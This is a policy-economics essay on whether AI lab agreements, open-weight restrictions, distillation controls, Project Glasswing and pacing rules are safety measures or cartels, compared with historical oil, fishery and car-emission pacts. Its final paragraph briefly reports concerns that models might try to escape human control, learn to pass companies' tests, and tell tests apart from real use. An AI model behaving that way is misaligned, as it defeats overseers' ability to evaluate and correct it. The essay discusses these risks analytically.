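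Those who want to restrict an entrant should first have to show that it adds danger that would not exist without it. A new model adds little danger if it only helps criminals do what older models already let them do.

The rule should also depend on how dangerous a model is, not on the firm's size or when it entered the market. If existing models can stay on sale while equally dangerous new ones need approval, the rule protects the firms that came first. Finally, the rule's supporters should have to show that no milder rule would work nearly as well. In the example, the grant is a milder rule, but the large firm has a reason not to suggest it, because it pays 600 with the grant, whereas without the grant the audit raises its profit by 300.

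### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration considered restrictions and that 235 companies signed a letter defending open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not.

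In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning them. On this account, that restriction would raise M, lower B and E, and leave H about the same, so it would clearly fail the outsider version of the welfare test.

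A ban on open models could cause large losses. A trade group for smaller technology companies called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of firms that use open models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Researchers would lose too, since they can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

The harder dispute is over testing. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory independent tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and proposed letting the government block dangerous ones. In July he asked for tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that open models can carry extra risk because it is hard to add safeguards or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

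David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to keep competitors out. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead, and wrote that AI was "too powerful to centralize". Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork.

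In an August post on X, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June has a similar exemption. It covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and has either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a research budget above $1 billion. Miller's start-up would almost certainly be exempt. The charge of capture is stronger for a company just above the threshold, which would face much the same requirements as Anthropic with far less revenue.

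Kahn sided with Amodei. He noted that large restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His comparison is a good answer to the claim that any regulation destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where only a handful of companies compete and losing one would matter much more.

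An exemption based on size protects entrants, but it can also exempt developers of dangerous models. A company with a dangerous model, $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would escape the June framework, although Amodei's July proposal would seem to cover it. Anthropic's framework allows for a later threshold based on capability, in case dangerous models become cheaper to train. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills often rely on computing power together with cost or revenue, whereas European rules let regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The European approach can target dangerous models more accurately, but it gives officials more discretion, which large companies might try to influence.

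Even a rule based on danger could restrict open models more than closed ones. Anthropic's framework would judge the risk that remains after a developer's safeguards. A closed model might pass because its developer can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, while an equally capable open model might fail because users can remove its safeguards. That difference is legitimate if the extra danger is real. The companies defending open weights replied that closed models also have risks, since thieves can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. They also argued that broad access helps defenders. Amodei doubted this for biology, where an attacker might act quickly but a defence could take years to deploy.

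He wanted to settle the question with tests, which seems right as long as they also measure how easily someone could steal the closed model. He also mentioned research on training methods that might make open weights safer. If these methods work, requiring them would be less restrictive than blocking a release.

*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite rule, which would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. The rule would hurt the leading companies most, and it would shrink the prize that makes labs race in Gan's model. But once the weights were published, no one could withdraw any dangerous capabilities those models had.

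Controls on chip exports, which Amodei also supports, raise a rival's costs more directly. He defends them by arguing that an authoritarian state with the strongest AI could gain permanent military superiority, whether or not its models are open. The controls target countries regardless of how dangerous a particular model is, so the case for them depends heavily on that argument. Miller objected that the controls had pushed China to build its own chip industry.

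### Copying through outputs

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is a cheaper way for developers who are behind to catch up. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation.

When a copier undercuts a leading lab, most of the lab's loss is a pecuniary externality, because buyers gain from the lower price. Labs can reply that they will invest less in new models if others can copy them cheaply. This argument would be strong in an ordinary industry, but it is weaker from companies that also say they are developing AI too fast. Copying narrows a lead much as open publication does in Gan's model, though with a delay and without the leader's consent. If labs acted together and succeeded in limiting copying, they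 could therefore make a lead more valuable and intensify the race.

The safety argument against copying is that it spreads dangerous capabilities to labs that may take fewer precautions. In the July statement, Amodei said that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier and partly defeat chip controls. To justify acting together on safety grounds, the labs would have to show that the copies are dangerous, not just cheap.

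Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, called distillation a form of learning rather than theft and noted that the leading labs had trained their own models on other people's work. He also reported doubts that Kimi K3 came from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters of open models fear that a campaign against copying would also restrict models developed without it. No reduction in danger could justify an independent developer losing customers to a false accusation.

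If labs share technical signs of an attack, such as unusual patterns of automated questions, each lab can protect its own model and still decide for itself whom to serve. An agreement to cut off a named company would be more like a boycott. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a department store that may have persuaded suppliers not to sell to Klor's, a smaller competitor. The labs would have no safety reason to exchange prices.

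Anthropic's framework would create a channel for large developers to report copying to a government agency and to each other. The agency's involvement would make it harder to use the channel for anything else. But only large developers would receive the reports besides the agency, so a small lab could miss a warning about an attack that also threatened its own model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in software. It formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, that gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, exclusive access so they could find and fix flaws in important systems. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, that the consortium could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

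Singh was mainly concerned about excluded firms. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could check theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. Members would also exchange technical information, and their shared practices could become standards that newcomers struggled to meet. Singh found the membership criteria unclear. She also recalled that OpenAI had once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, but the expected large-scale harm did not follow its release.

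In his June essay, Amodei describes Mythos as proof that AI can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. If he is right, immediate public release would have given attackers the model before defenders had fixed the flaws, so some limit on access was part of correcting the shared risk. American law generally lets a company choose its own customers. Singh wrote of a collective decision to exclude others, but gave no evidence that members helped Anthropic decide whom to admit. Without that, the boycott charge is fairly weak, though information sharing among competitors could still raise a problem.

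Excluding a firm from Glasswing hurts competition and leaves the firm's users exposed to flaws it could have fixed. Suppose that admitting a small browser maker would spare its users $5 million in expected damage but raise the chance of a leak by 0.01 percentage points. If a leak would cost the public $10 billion, the added risk comes to $1 million, and outsiders gain from admitting the firm. If the firm's poor security raised the chance by 0.1 percentage points, the added risk would be $10 million and Anthropic should keep it out, though the firm's size would not matter in either case.

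Singh suggested asking the Justice Department to review the consortium, including how long the exclusive access lasts and what members may do with it. The department quickly reviewed joint work by medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Published admission criteria and an end date would address much of Singh's objection without giving attackers the model.

### Who stays in front

A slowdown can also hold back entrants without raising their costs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In his August post, Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrain the best models but not those catching up, which would hurt the leaders' business. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without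 sacrificing commercial advantage". These statements are hard to reconcile if he meant a leader's advantage over followers, but they fit together better if he meant that no lab would fall behind because it had slowed down alone.

Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower's scores 90, and both normally gain 2 points a month. The follower is 5 months behind. The table shows where they would stand after 10 months under different rules.

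| | Leader | Follower | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 120 | 110 | 5 months |
| **Both may gain 1 point a month** | 110 | 100 | 10 months |
| **Only the leader must slow to 1 point a month** | 110 | 110 | None |
| **Nobody may go above 106** | 106 | 106 | None |
| **Both stop completely** | 100 | 90 | 5 months once work resumes |

Applying the same speed limit to everyone keeps the ranking the same and doubles the leader's lead in time. A limit on the leader alone, or a common ceiling, lets the follower catch up, but only if it lasts long enough. The leader reaches the ceiling of 106 points after 3 months and the follower after 8, so if the ceiling is lifted after 6 months, the follower is still 4 points behind.

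According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something close to a ceiling. Labs would adopt common limits and wait to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a leader that was better at later training could stay ahead without crossing a limit based on loss alone. The leader might also cross each limit sooner if it could afford more safety research, a fixed cost that it spreads over more customers.

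Even a follower that catches up in capability may not win customers. Some economists warn that AI companies benefit from a cycle in which more users provide more training data, the data improves the models, and better models attract more users. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) disputes that this makes AI a natural monopoly. But if the cycle is strong, a leader could keep collecting data during a pause and end it further ahead.

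The choice between a speed limit and a ceiling matters even more in a law than in a private pact, because followers cannot opt out of a law. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both speed limits and pacing among its principles for legislation. A ceiling would let followers catch up, which would help buyers and entrants. But it would also leave several labs close together when it was lifted, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a visibly close race is more dangerous.

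## Oil, fisheries and car emissions: past pacts with two effects

Oil producers in Oklahoma and Texas raced one another to pump oil in the 1920s, and tried several remedies that people now suggest for AI labs, including private agreements, compulsory limits and joint operation. Oil usually lies under pressure between a layer of gas and a layer of water. A well lets that pressure push oil up from the surrounding rock, including rock beneath the neighbours' land. American law gave oil to whoever brought it to the surface, so a producer who waited lost oil to the neighbours.

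The race wasted oil as well as money, because fast pumping lets the pressure fall and traps part of the oil underground. A federal board estimated in the 1920s that competing producers recovered 20 to 25 percent of a field's oil, when controlled production could recover 85 to 90 percent (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*). On the Hendrick field in West Texas, producers drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly.

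This harm falls mainly on the racers, unlike smoke from a cement kiln. Preventing it raises M, the members' combined payoff, without taking anything from customers. Future buyers also gain, because less oil stays trapped underground.

When a field had few producers, they could sometimes stop the race themselves. On the Yates field, next to Hendrick, six firms agreed on wells and output within two months of the field's discovery. They later asked the state to enforce the agreement because they feared an antitrust suit. Libecap and Wiggins studied five fields and found that private agreements succeeded only where ownership was about as concentrated as in a field split equally among fewer than five firms. This finding is mildly encouraging for a pact among three or four AI labs, though the same concentration would help them run a cartel.

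### The East Texas quotas

The East Texas oil field, discovered in October 1930, had hundreds of small producers and cheap, shallow wells. By the summer of 1931, oil sold for 6 cents a barrel and cost about 80 cents to produce, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, had already ordered producers to cut output. Alfred MacMillan, a producer whose wells could produce 50,000 barrels a day, sued over his quota of 1,455.

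Texas law let the Railroad Commission prevent physical waste, such as oil lost underground, but not "economic waste". In *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1931), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas took "economic waste" to mean the fall in price during a glut. The distinction between the two kinds of waste is close to that between a real and a pecuniary externality. The court found that the commission had set its quotas without testing how much oil each owner could safely produce. The commission had also urged buyers to refuse oil from anyone who exceeded a quota. The judges called the commission's conservation purpose a "thinly veiled pretense" for raising prices and struck down the orders against MacMillan.

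They were probably too quick to dismiss the claim that slower production would recover more oil, which they regarded as largely speculation. Their distinction also left out the steel and labour wasted on unnecessary wells, even when no oil is lost. But they had good reason to doubt that a limit chosen to suit the market would also be right for the reservoir.

Politicians were more open about prices. In August 1931 Oklahoma's governor sent troops into two large oil fields and said they would stay until oil reached a dollar a barrel. A limit meant only to conserve oil would depend on reservoir pressure rather than the price. Two weeks later the governor of Texas, a former president of the Humble oil company, sent 1,100 soldiers to East Texas after 1,200 producers met and asked him to. In September a new order limited the field to 400,000 barrels a day and each well to 225. The price rose almost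 overnight from 2 cents to 85 cents a barrel, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

East Texas produced about 738,000 barrels a day in August. At 2 cents each, that oil would have brought in about $15,000 a day, while 400,000 barrels at 85 cents would bring in $340,000. Buyers of those 400,000 barrels would pay $332,000 a day more than before. To make up for this, each of the 338,000 barrels left underground would have to be worth about a dollar more to future buyers than they paid for it. That seems unlikely, so the order probably fails the outsider version of the test, at least against the glut it ended. It probably passes the total-welfare version, because it discouraged people from spending far more on producing oil than anyone would pay for it. The case for passing is weaker than the gap between the 2-cent price and the 80-cent cost suggests, since some of that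 cost was for wells already drilled.

The order also started a new race to drill, because it set quotas per well. Producers drilled an average of 110 wells a week over the next year and a half, and the commission had to cut the quota from 225 barrels a well to 37. State law allowed 40 barrels for wells that needed pumping, so producers put $3,500 pumps on wells that flowed without them. A congressional committee later reported that the rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells, which at $26,000 each comes to about $600 million. Libecap and Wiggins explain the quota per well as a concession to small producers, who relied on draining their neighbours' oil and would have resisted a quota based on acreage even more strongly.

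Even with this concession, many producers broke the limits and smuggled the extra "hot oil" across state lines. In May 1933 output passed a million barrels a day and the price fell to 4 cents. The federal government then banned shipments of hot oil between states, which made the quotas easier to enforce.

Meanwhile, the law had become more favorable to quotas. In 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's quotas as a way to prevent waste, without ruling on the part of the statute that opponents said regulated prices. Texas rewrote its definition of waste and let its commission consider market demand. From the 1940s through the 1960s, the commission worked with other states to keep oil prices high and supported restrictions on foreign oil, according to Scientific American's *World's First Oil Cartel Deep in the Heart of Texas*.

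Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields that bears on whether the quotas conserved oil. Fifteen years after discovery, fields found before regulation were producing 8.6 percent of their peak output, and fields found after it were producing 73.9 percent. This is weaker evidence of conservation than it looks, because a quota lowers the peak, which would raise the percentage even if the quota saved no oil.

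Industry sources claimed in the late 1940s that the rules in four states saved about $10 billion a year in unnecessary wells. The economist Morris Adelman estimated that such rules added $4 billion a year to production costs, according to Libecap and Wiggins, or $2 billion, according to a later paper by Libecap. These claims may not conflict, because the industry was comparing the quotas with an unrestricted race, whereas Adelman seems to have compared them with efficient production. Quotas could have been better than racing and still much worse than efficient production.

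### One operator for the whole field

That alternative was unitization, in which the owners let a single operator run the whole field and divide the net revenue by an agreed formula. Nobody gains by draining a neighbour's land, because each owner's share is the same wherever the oil comes up. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite an industry estimate that fully unitized fields would yield 44 percent of their oil and partly unitized ones 39 percent. In some fields driven by dissolved gas, early unitization might recover two to five times as much oil as unrestricted production.

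In a field too small to affect the price of oil, which is 1 a barrel in this example, owners racing each other to pump the oil might recover 25 barrels and spend all 25 of their revenue on wells and tanks. Under unitization, a single operator might recover 50 barrels and spend 10, so the owners gain 40. Buyers pay no more and eventually get more oil. Unitization therefore passes both versions of the welfare test, even though the owners no longer compete to produce oil from the field.

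Unitization would be harder to approve if the field were large. East Texas supplied half of American demand in 1931, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. A single operator there could have raised the price by producing less than the reservoir allowed. Unitization ends the race to pump without restricting the market only if the field competes with many others.

Most American fields were small enough, but by 1947 owners had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000. They struggled to agree on shares because each knew more about its own land than about anyone else's. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

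Owners agreed more easily before anyone had drilled, because nobody knew whose land was best. On federal land, the government encouraged agreement at that stage, and unitization became common. Oklahoma let owners with 63 percent of a field bind the rest, while Texas required everyone to agree. By 1975 fully unitized fields produced 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil but only 20 percent of Texas's. AI labs would probably also find it easier to agree to share the prize from winning their race before one of them had a clear lead.

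### Fishermen and their price floors

Fishermen also race for something that belongs to whoever takes it first. A crew that leaves fish to breed cannot be sure that others will do the same, so together the crews may catch more than the stock can replace. Governments have often responded by shortening the season, which encourages owners to buy bigger boats and catch as much as possible before it closes.

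Adler (2004), in *Conservation Through Collusion*, argued that American antitrust law had discouraged fishermen from solving this problem themselves. Beginning in the 1930s, courts condemned fishermen's associations for setting prices or limiting catches, even when the restrictions might have conserved fish. Yandle (1998) had noted the same legal risk for shrimpers and oystermen who meet to limit their catch.

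The most persuasive example in Adler's shorter account, *Conservation Cartels*, is the Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association in Mississippi. Its members would not sell shrimp below a minimum price, which varied with the size of the shrimp. For small shrimp, the minimum was generally above the market price, so packers bought fewer and boats waited for the shrimp to grow. For large shrimp, it was generally no higher than the market price. A jury convicted the association, which appealed to the Fifth Circuit in *Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association v. United States* (1956). Years after the prosecution, government rules also discouraged boats from catching small shrimp early in the season.

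Suppose a boat can catch 100 kilos of small shrimp worth 2 a kilo. If every boat waits, the surviving shrimp will weigh 150 kilos and sell for 3 a kilo, so their value rises from 200 to 450. A boat that waits alone leaves them to its rivals. A minimum price for small shrimp can therefore stop boats from racing to catch them, without making large shrimp scarcer. The minimum price would probably pass both versions of the test if buyers gained more from the larger shrimp than excluded boats lost. The association did exclude boats, because its contracts barred the packers who signed them from buying from non-members.

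Other associations are harder to defend on conservation grounds. The Atlantic Fishermen's Union set minimum prices and limited how much of each species a boat could land. Its stated aims were better working conditions and a fair share of profits. In southern California, a union with about 75 percent of local fishermen set minimum prices and boycotted dealers who refused its contract. These restrictions left more fish in the sea, but apparently nobody had chosen them to keep the catch within what the stock could replace.

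The Monterey sardine case shows how much the judgment of a pact can depend on what would have happened if the court had allowed it. Frank Manaka sued in 1940 because local canneries bought sardines only from members of a price-setting association, and he was not a member. The court ruled against the association even though it claimed to be conserving fish. California's sardine catch fell from a peak of more than 500,000 tons a year in the 1930s to below 20,000 tons by the early 1950s. Adler suggests that the association might have prevented the collapse, but accepts that overfishing or changes in the sea might have caused it anyway.

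Suppose the association would have held the catch to 375,000 tons a year for the ten years before a collapse. Buyers would have gone without 1.25 million tons over that decade. If the restraint had been certain to save the fishery, they would then have gained 355,000 tons a year and recovered the loss in about three and a half years. If it had only a one in ten chance of working, they would have needed about 35 years to break even on average. Neither figure discounts the later fish for interest. The total-welfare version is easier to satisfy because it also counts the higher profits that members earned in the meantime.

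Adler accepts that most associations wanted higher profits but argues that a smaller catch helps the fish whatever the motive. This is true, but the most profitable catch depends on demand as well as the number of fish. When demand rises, members may want to catch more even if the stock is shrinking. Adler's defence of exclusive contracts is stronger. Canneries are easier to watch than boats, and members have little reason to leave fish for next year if newcomers can take them. Manaka's exclusion might therefore have been necessary to protect the sardines, but it also protected the association's prices.

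Libecap's work suggests that disagreement among fishermen was a bigger obstacle to catch limits than antitrust law. Fishermen differ in skill and equipment, and the most successful already do well out of the race to catch fish, so they rarely agree on limits. He favours systems in which a public authority caps the yearly catch and gives fishermen shares that they can trade. A fisherman with a guaranteed share doesn't need to hurry and benefits if the stock grows. Fishermen can still compete on price. Iceland adopted such a system in 1984, New Zealand in 1986 and the United States in 1990.

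Adler notes that American law is also more tolerant when fishermen divide up a catch that the government has already capped. Where there is no cap, he wants courts to examine the effects of each agreement instead of condemning it per se. That seems reasonable for a restriction like the one on small shrimp, though a court would need evidence about the fish beyond the members' assurances.

### Car makers and smog

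The oil producers and fishermen restricted a harmful activity, but in January 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to hold back a remedy for air pollution. Exhaust fumes caused about 60 percent of the country's air pollution, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the government had encouraged the companies to work together on reducing them. The suit alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay pollution controls since 1953.

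In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government charged General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from others. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting guilt or paying a fine. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

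The patent-sharing agreement the companies had signed in 1955 shows how cooperation could cause delay. A company that must let its rivals use a better device cannot win many customers with it, so it has less reason to develop one. As in Gan's model, sharing weakens the race to develop whatever the members share. This helps the public if the shared technology is the source of the danger, but can hurt the public if the technology would reduce it.

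Companies could also keep regulators ignorant by acting together. A regulator can require a device from every company once one of them shows that it works, but has little evidence to contradict them if they all insist that it is impractical.

The table shows the effects of a one-year delay, assuming that a device adds 20 to the price of a car and prevents 90 in smog damage, and that carmakers save 5 per car on research by waiting.

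| | Makers | Car buyers | Public | Outsiders together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the delay, per car** | 5 | 20 | −90 | −70 | −65 |

The delay fails both versions of the test, but buyers pay less for their cars. Under a standard that counted only effects on buyers, the agreement would pass if less than about 22 percent of the smog damage fell on them. The European washing-machine agreement had the opposite effects, making the product cleaner and raising its price. A regulator who looked only for higher prices would miss an agreement like the one alleged in 1969.

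It is uncertain how much delay the car makers caused, since the settlement left the allegations untested. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a later group of private suits, conceded that proof of a specific delay was not at issue and that there was no conspiracy to stop outside firms from making the equipment. If outside firms could have supplied it just as quickly, the agreement did less harm, but those firms would still have needed the car makers to install it.

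The ban on sharing information also had a drawback, because some joint research might have produced cleaner cars sooner. By 1981 the Justice Department had agreed to let the settlement's restrictions lapse, but a court set aside its approval because the department and the companies had not followed the required procedure.

### What the limit followed

| Restriction | Enforced by | Effect on price | Total-welfare version | Outsider version |
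|---|---|---|---|---|
| **East Texas quotas, September 1931** | State officials and soldiers | Rose from 2 to 85 cents a barrel | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| **One operator on a small oil field** | The owners' contract | Little or none | Passes | Passes |
| **Minimum price for small shrimp** | The association and packers | Rose for small shrimp | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| **Minimum price for all fish** | Unions and dealers | Probably rose | Uncertain | Fails unless it saves enough fish |
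| **Alleged delay of car pollution controls** | The car makers | Cars probably cheaper | Fails if the controls were worth their cost | Fails if the controls were worth their cost |

The East Texas quotas and the single operator both kept oil underground, but the conditions for relaxing the limit differed. An operator could pump faster if the pressure allowed it, whereas Oklahoma's governor was waiting for oil to reach a certain price. The condition for lifting a limit also matters when AI labs agree to pause. A pause that ends when a dangerous capability is under control is tied more closely to the harm than one that ends on a date that suits the members' next products.

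A pact with a well-chosen limit can still become a cartel if its members are free to tighten the limit. Operators of a small oil field who produced too little would only lose sales to other fields. Fishermen with catch shares cannot easily raise the price by agreeing on a smaller total catch, because a public authority sets the total. Frontier labs are more like the oil producers of East Texas, since together they supply much of their market. A pact among the labs would be safer for customers if someone outside it set the limit.

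The car case shows why it is also necessary to check whether a pact delays safety work, which can't be judged from price or output. An agreement to stop all advanced AI research would also stop some of the safety research that makes a pause useful. Joint safety research can also delay safety improvements if each lab waits for the others to pay for it or nobody has to use the results. A pact that shares safety research should therefore set dates by which members must adopt what works, and leave each lab free to adopt it sooner and tell regulators that it has.

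## Testing a pact when the harm is catastrophic and uncertain

Smog and wasted oil do limited harm, so a pact that prevents them can still fail the welfare test by costing customers too much. If the harm is human extinction, hardly any cost is too much. Suppose a pact among AI labs costs customers $500 billion and guards against a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. If each life counts for $1 million, a figure chosen for illustration, the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. Let Δ be the amount by which the pact lowers its probability. Leaving entrants aside, the pact passes the outsider version if

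Δ × $8,000 trillion ≥ $500 billion, or Δ ≥ 1/16,000.

At the $10 million or so a life that Jones's estimate implies, 1 in 160,000 would be enough.

Defenders of almost any restriction can claim that much. Suppose the labs agree to raise subscription prices together, at the same cost of $500 billion, and add a clause requiring each lab to warn the others when a model behaves dangerously. If the warnings lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, they are worth $800 billion, so the whole agreement passes, including the price-fixing. If they lower it by only 1 in 20,000, the agreement fails, but no known method could distinguish between the two figures.

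An opponent could use the same arithmetic against a good pact, arguing that a slowdown would send a few researchers to a careless lab and so raise the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 16,000. That would cost outsiders an expected $500 billion even if customers paid nothing. With stakes this large, the result depends almost entirely on whether the pact makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and what customers pay hardly matters, although it is the main sign of a cartel.

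### Testing each clause

It is better to judge each clause by what it adds to the rest of the pact, as with the safety standard and the price agreement in the worked example. Suppose the $500 billion pact has two clauses. A pace limit delays new models, which costs customers $200 billion and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. A price floor costs them $300 billion and does nothing for safety. The whole pact leaves outsiders $7,500 billion better off, so it passes easily. The floor still fails, because outsiders would be $7,800 billion better off without it.

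The labs might reply that the floor pays for safety research. Suppose they spend $20 billion of the proceeds on research that lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further 1 in 20,000, a reduction worth $400 billion. The floor then passes the test by $100 billion. Testing clauses separately has the same weakness as testing the whole pact, because even a clause that costs $300 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 1 in 27,000.

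Testing a pact therefore also requires comparing each clause with the least restrictive way to get the same safety. Here, customers could pay for the research through a $20 billion levy while the labs kept competing on price.

| Amounts in billions of dollars | Cost to customers | Value of the safety gained | Net gain to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace limit and price floor** | 500 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
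| **Pace limit alone** | 200 | 8,000 | 7,800 |
| **Pace limit, and price floor that funds research** | 500 | 8,400 | 7,900 |
| **Pace limit, and levy that funds research** | 220 | 8,400 | 8,180 |

The floor and the levy pay for the same research, so a regulator could compare them without knowing the value of a life or the probability of catastrophe. The levy saves customers $280 billion, which the regulator could estimate from prices and research budgets. The indispensability condition in European law calls for much the same comparison.

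Members could still claim that the levy is slightly less effective than the price floor, and a shortfall of only about 1 in 29,000 would outweigh the $280 billion that the levy saves customers. But the regulator could ask for a larger levy, and doubling it would still leave customers $260 billion ahead. To justify the price floor, members would have to name something that high prices achieve and money cannot. They might say that profits give each lab something to lose by cheating, but fines can do the same.

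Clauses can also depend on each other. A limit may achieve little unless someone inspects the labs, and inspectors need a limit to check against. Removing either clause loses most of the safety, so both rightly pass the test. Duplicate clauses can both wrongly fail it. If a cap on computing power and a cap on training runs slow the labs equally well, removing only one doesn't reduce safety. A regulator that tested each cap against the full pact would therefore strike out both and lose the protection they gave. It should instead remove one and then test what is left. Labs might also combine two restrictions in one clause, such as a rule that nobody may release a new model or discount an old one before a certain date. The regulator would then need to test the delay and the ban on discounts separately.

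This method is less useful for deciding how long a pace limit should last. Another month of delay that costs customers $20 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400,000. There may be no milder way to give safety researchers that extra time, so the regulator has to estimate what the delay itself achieves.

### Hazard, delay and outside firms

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a pact, and f the fraction of it that the pact would remove if nobody else reacted. If firms outside the pact undo a fraction u of that benefit, then

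Δ = p × f × (1 − u).

Estimates of p vary widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, while Amodei has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10 percent for the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues say they expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

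The last column below shows how much of the danger the $500 billion pact would have to remove to break even, if the event killed everyone.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Share of the danger to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| **Experts** | AI-related catastrophe | By 2050 | 2% | 0.31% |
| **Hinton** | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% | 0.06% |
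| **Hubinger** | AI kills all humans | A decade | Over 10% | Under 0.06% |
| **Amodei** | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% | 0.025% |
| **Hinton, in April 2024** | Existential threat | Not given | Over 50% | Under 0.013% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events and periods. An AI-related catastrophe could leave most people alive, and the pact would then have to remove more of the danger than the table shows to pass. Still, the dispute over p matters less to the test than it might seem, because a pact that removed a twentieth of the danger would pass at every estimate in the table.

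Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such estimates have no data behind them. They are personal judgements, since nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI. But that is a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones. The estimates also change as people repeat them. Hubinger's "next decade" becomes "by 2030" later in Shendruk's article, which is less than half as long.

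Opinion surveys do little to narrow the range. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a researcher could hold that view whether they put p at 1 percent or 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun publishing forecasts by a group of leading AI models, which it considers nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. However, accuracy on questions that are soon settled is only weak evidence of accuracy about an unprecedented disaster. Companies that might join a pact also make some of the leading models, so those models' forecasts would be awkward evidence for the pact.

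There is even less evidence about f. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent, but he fitted that rate to another group's judgement, and researchers would struggle to check it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether models might try to escape human control, and that training may just teach them to do well on the companies' tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A lab could therefore spend a year's pause on safety research and still be unable to show that its next model was safer.

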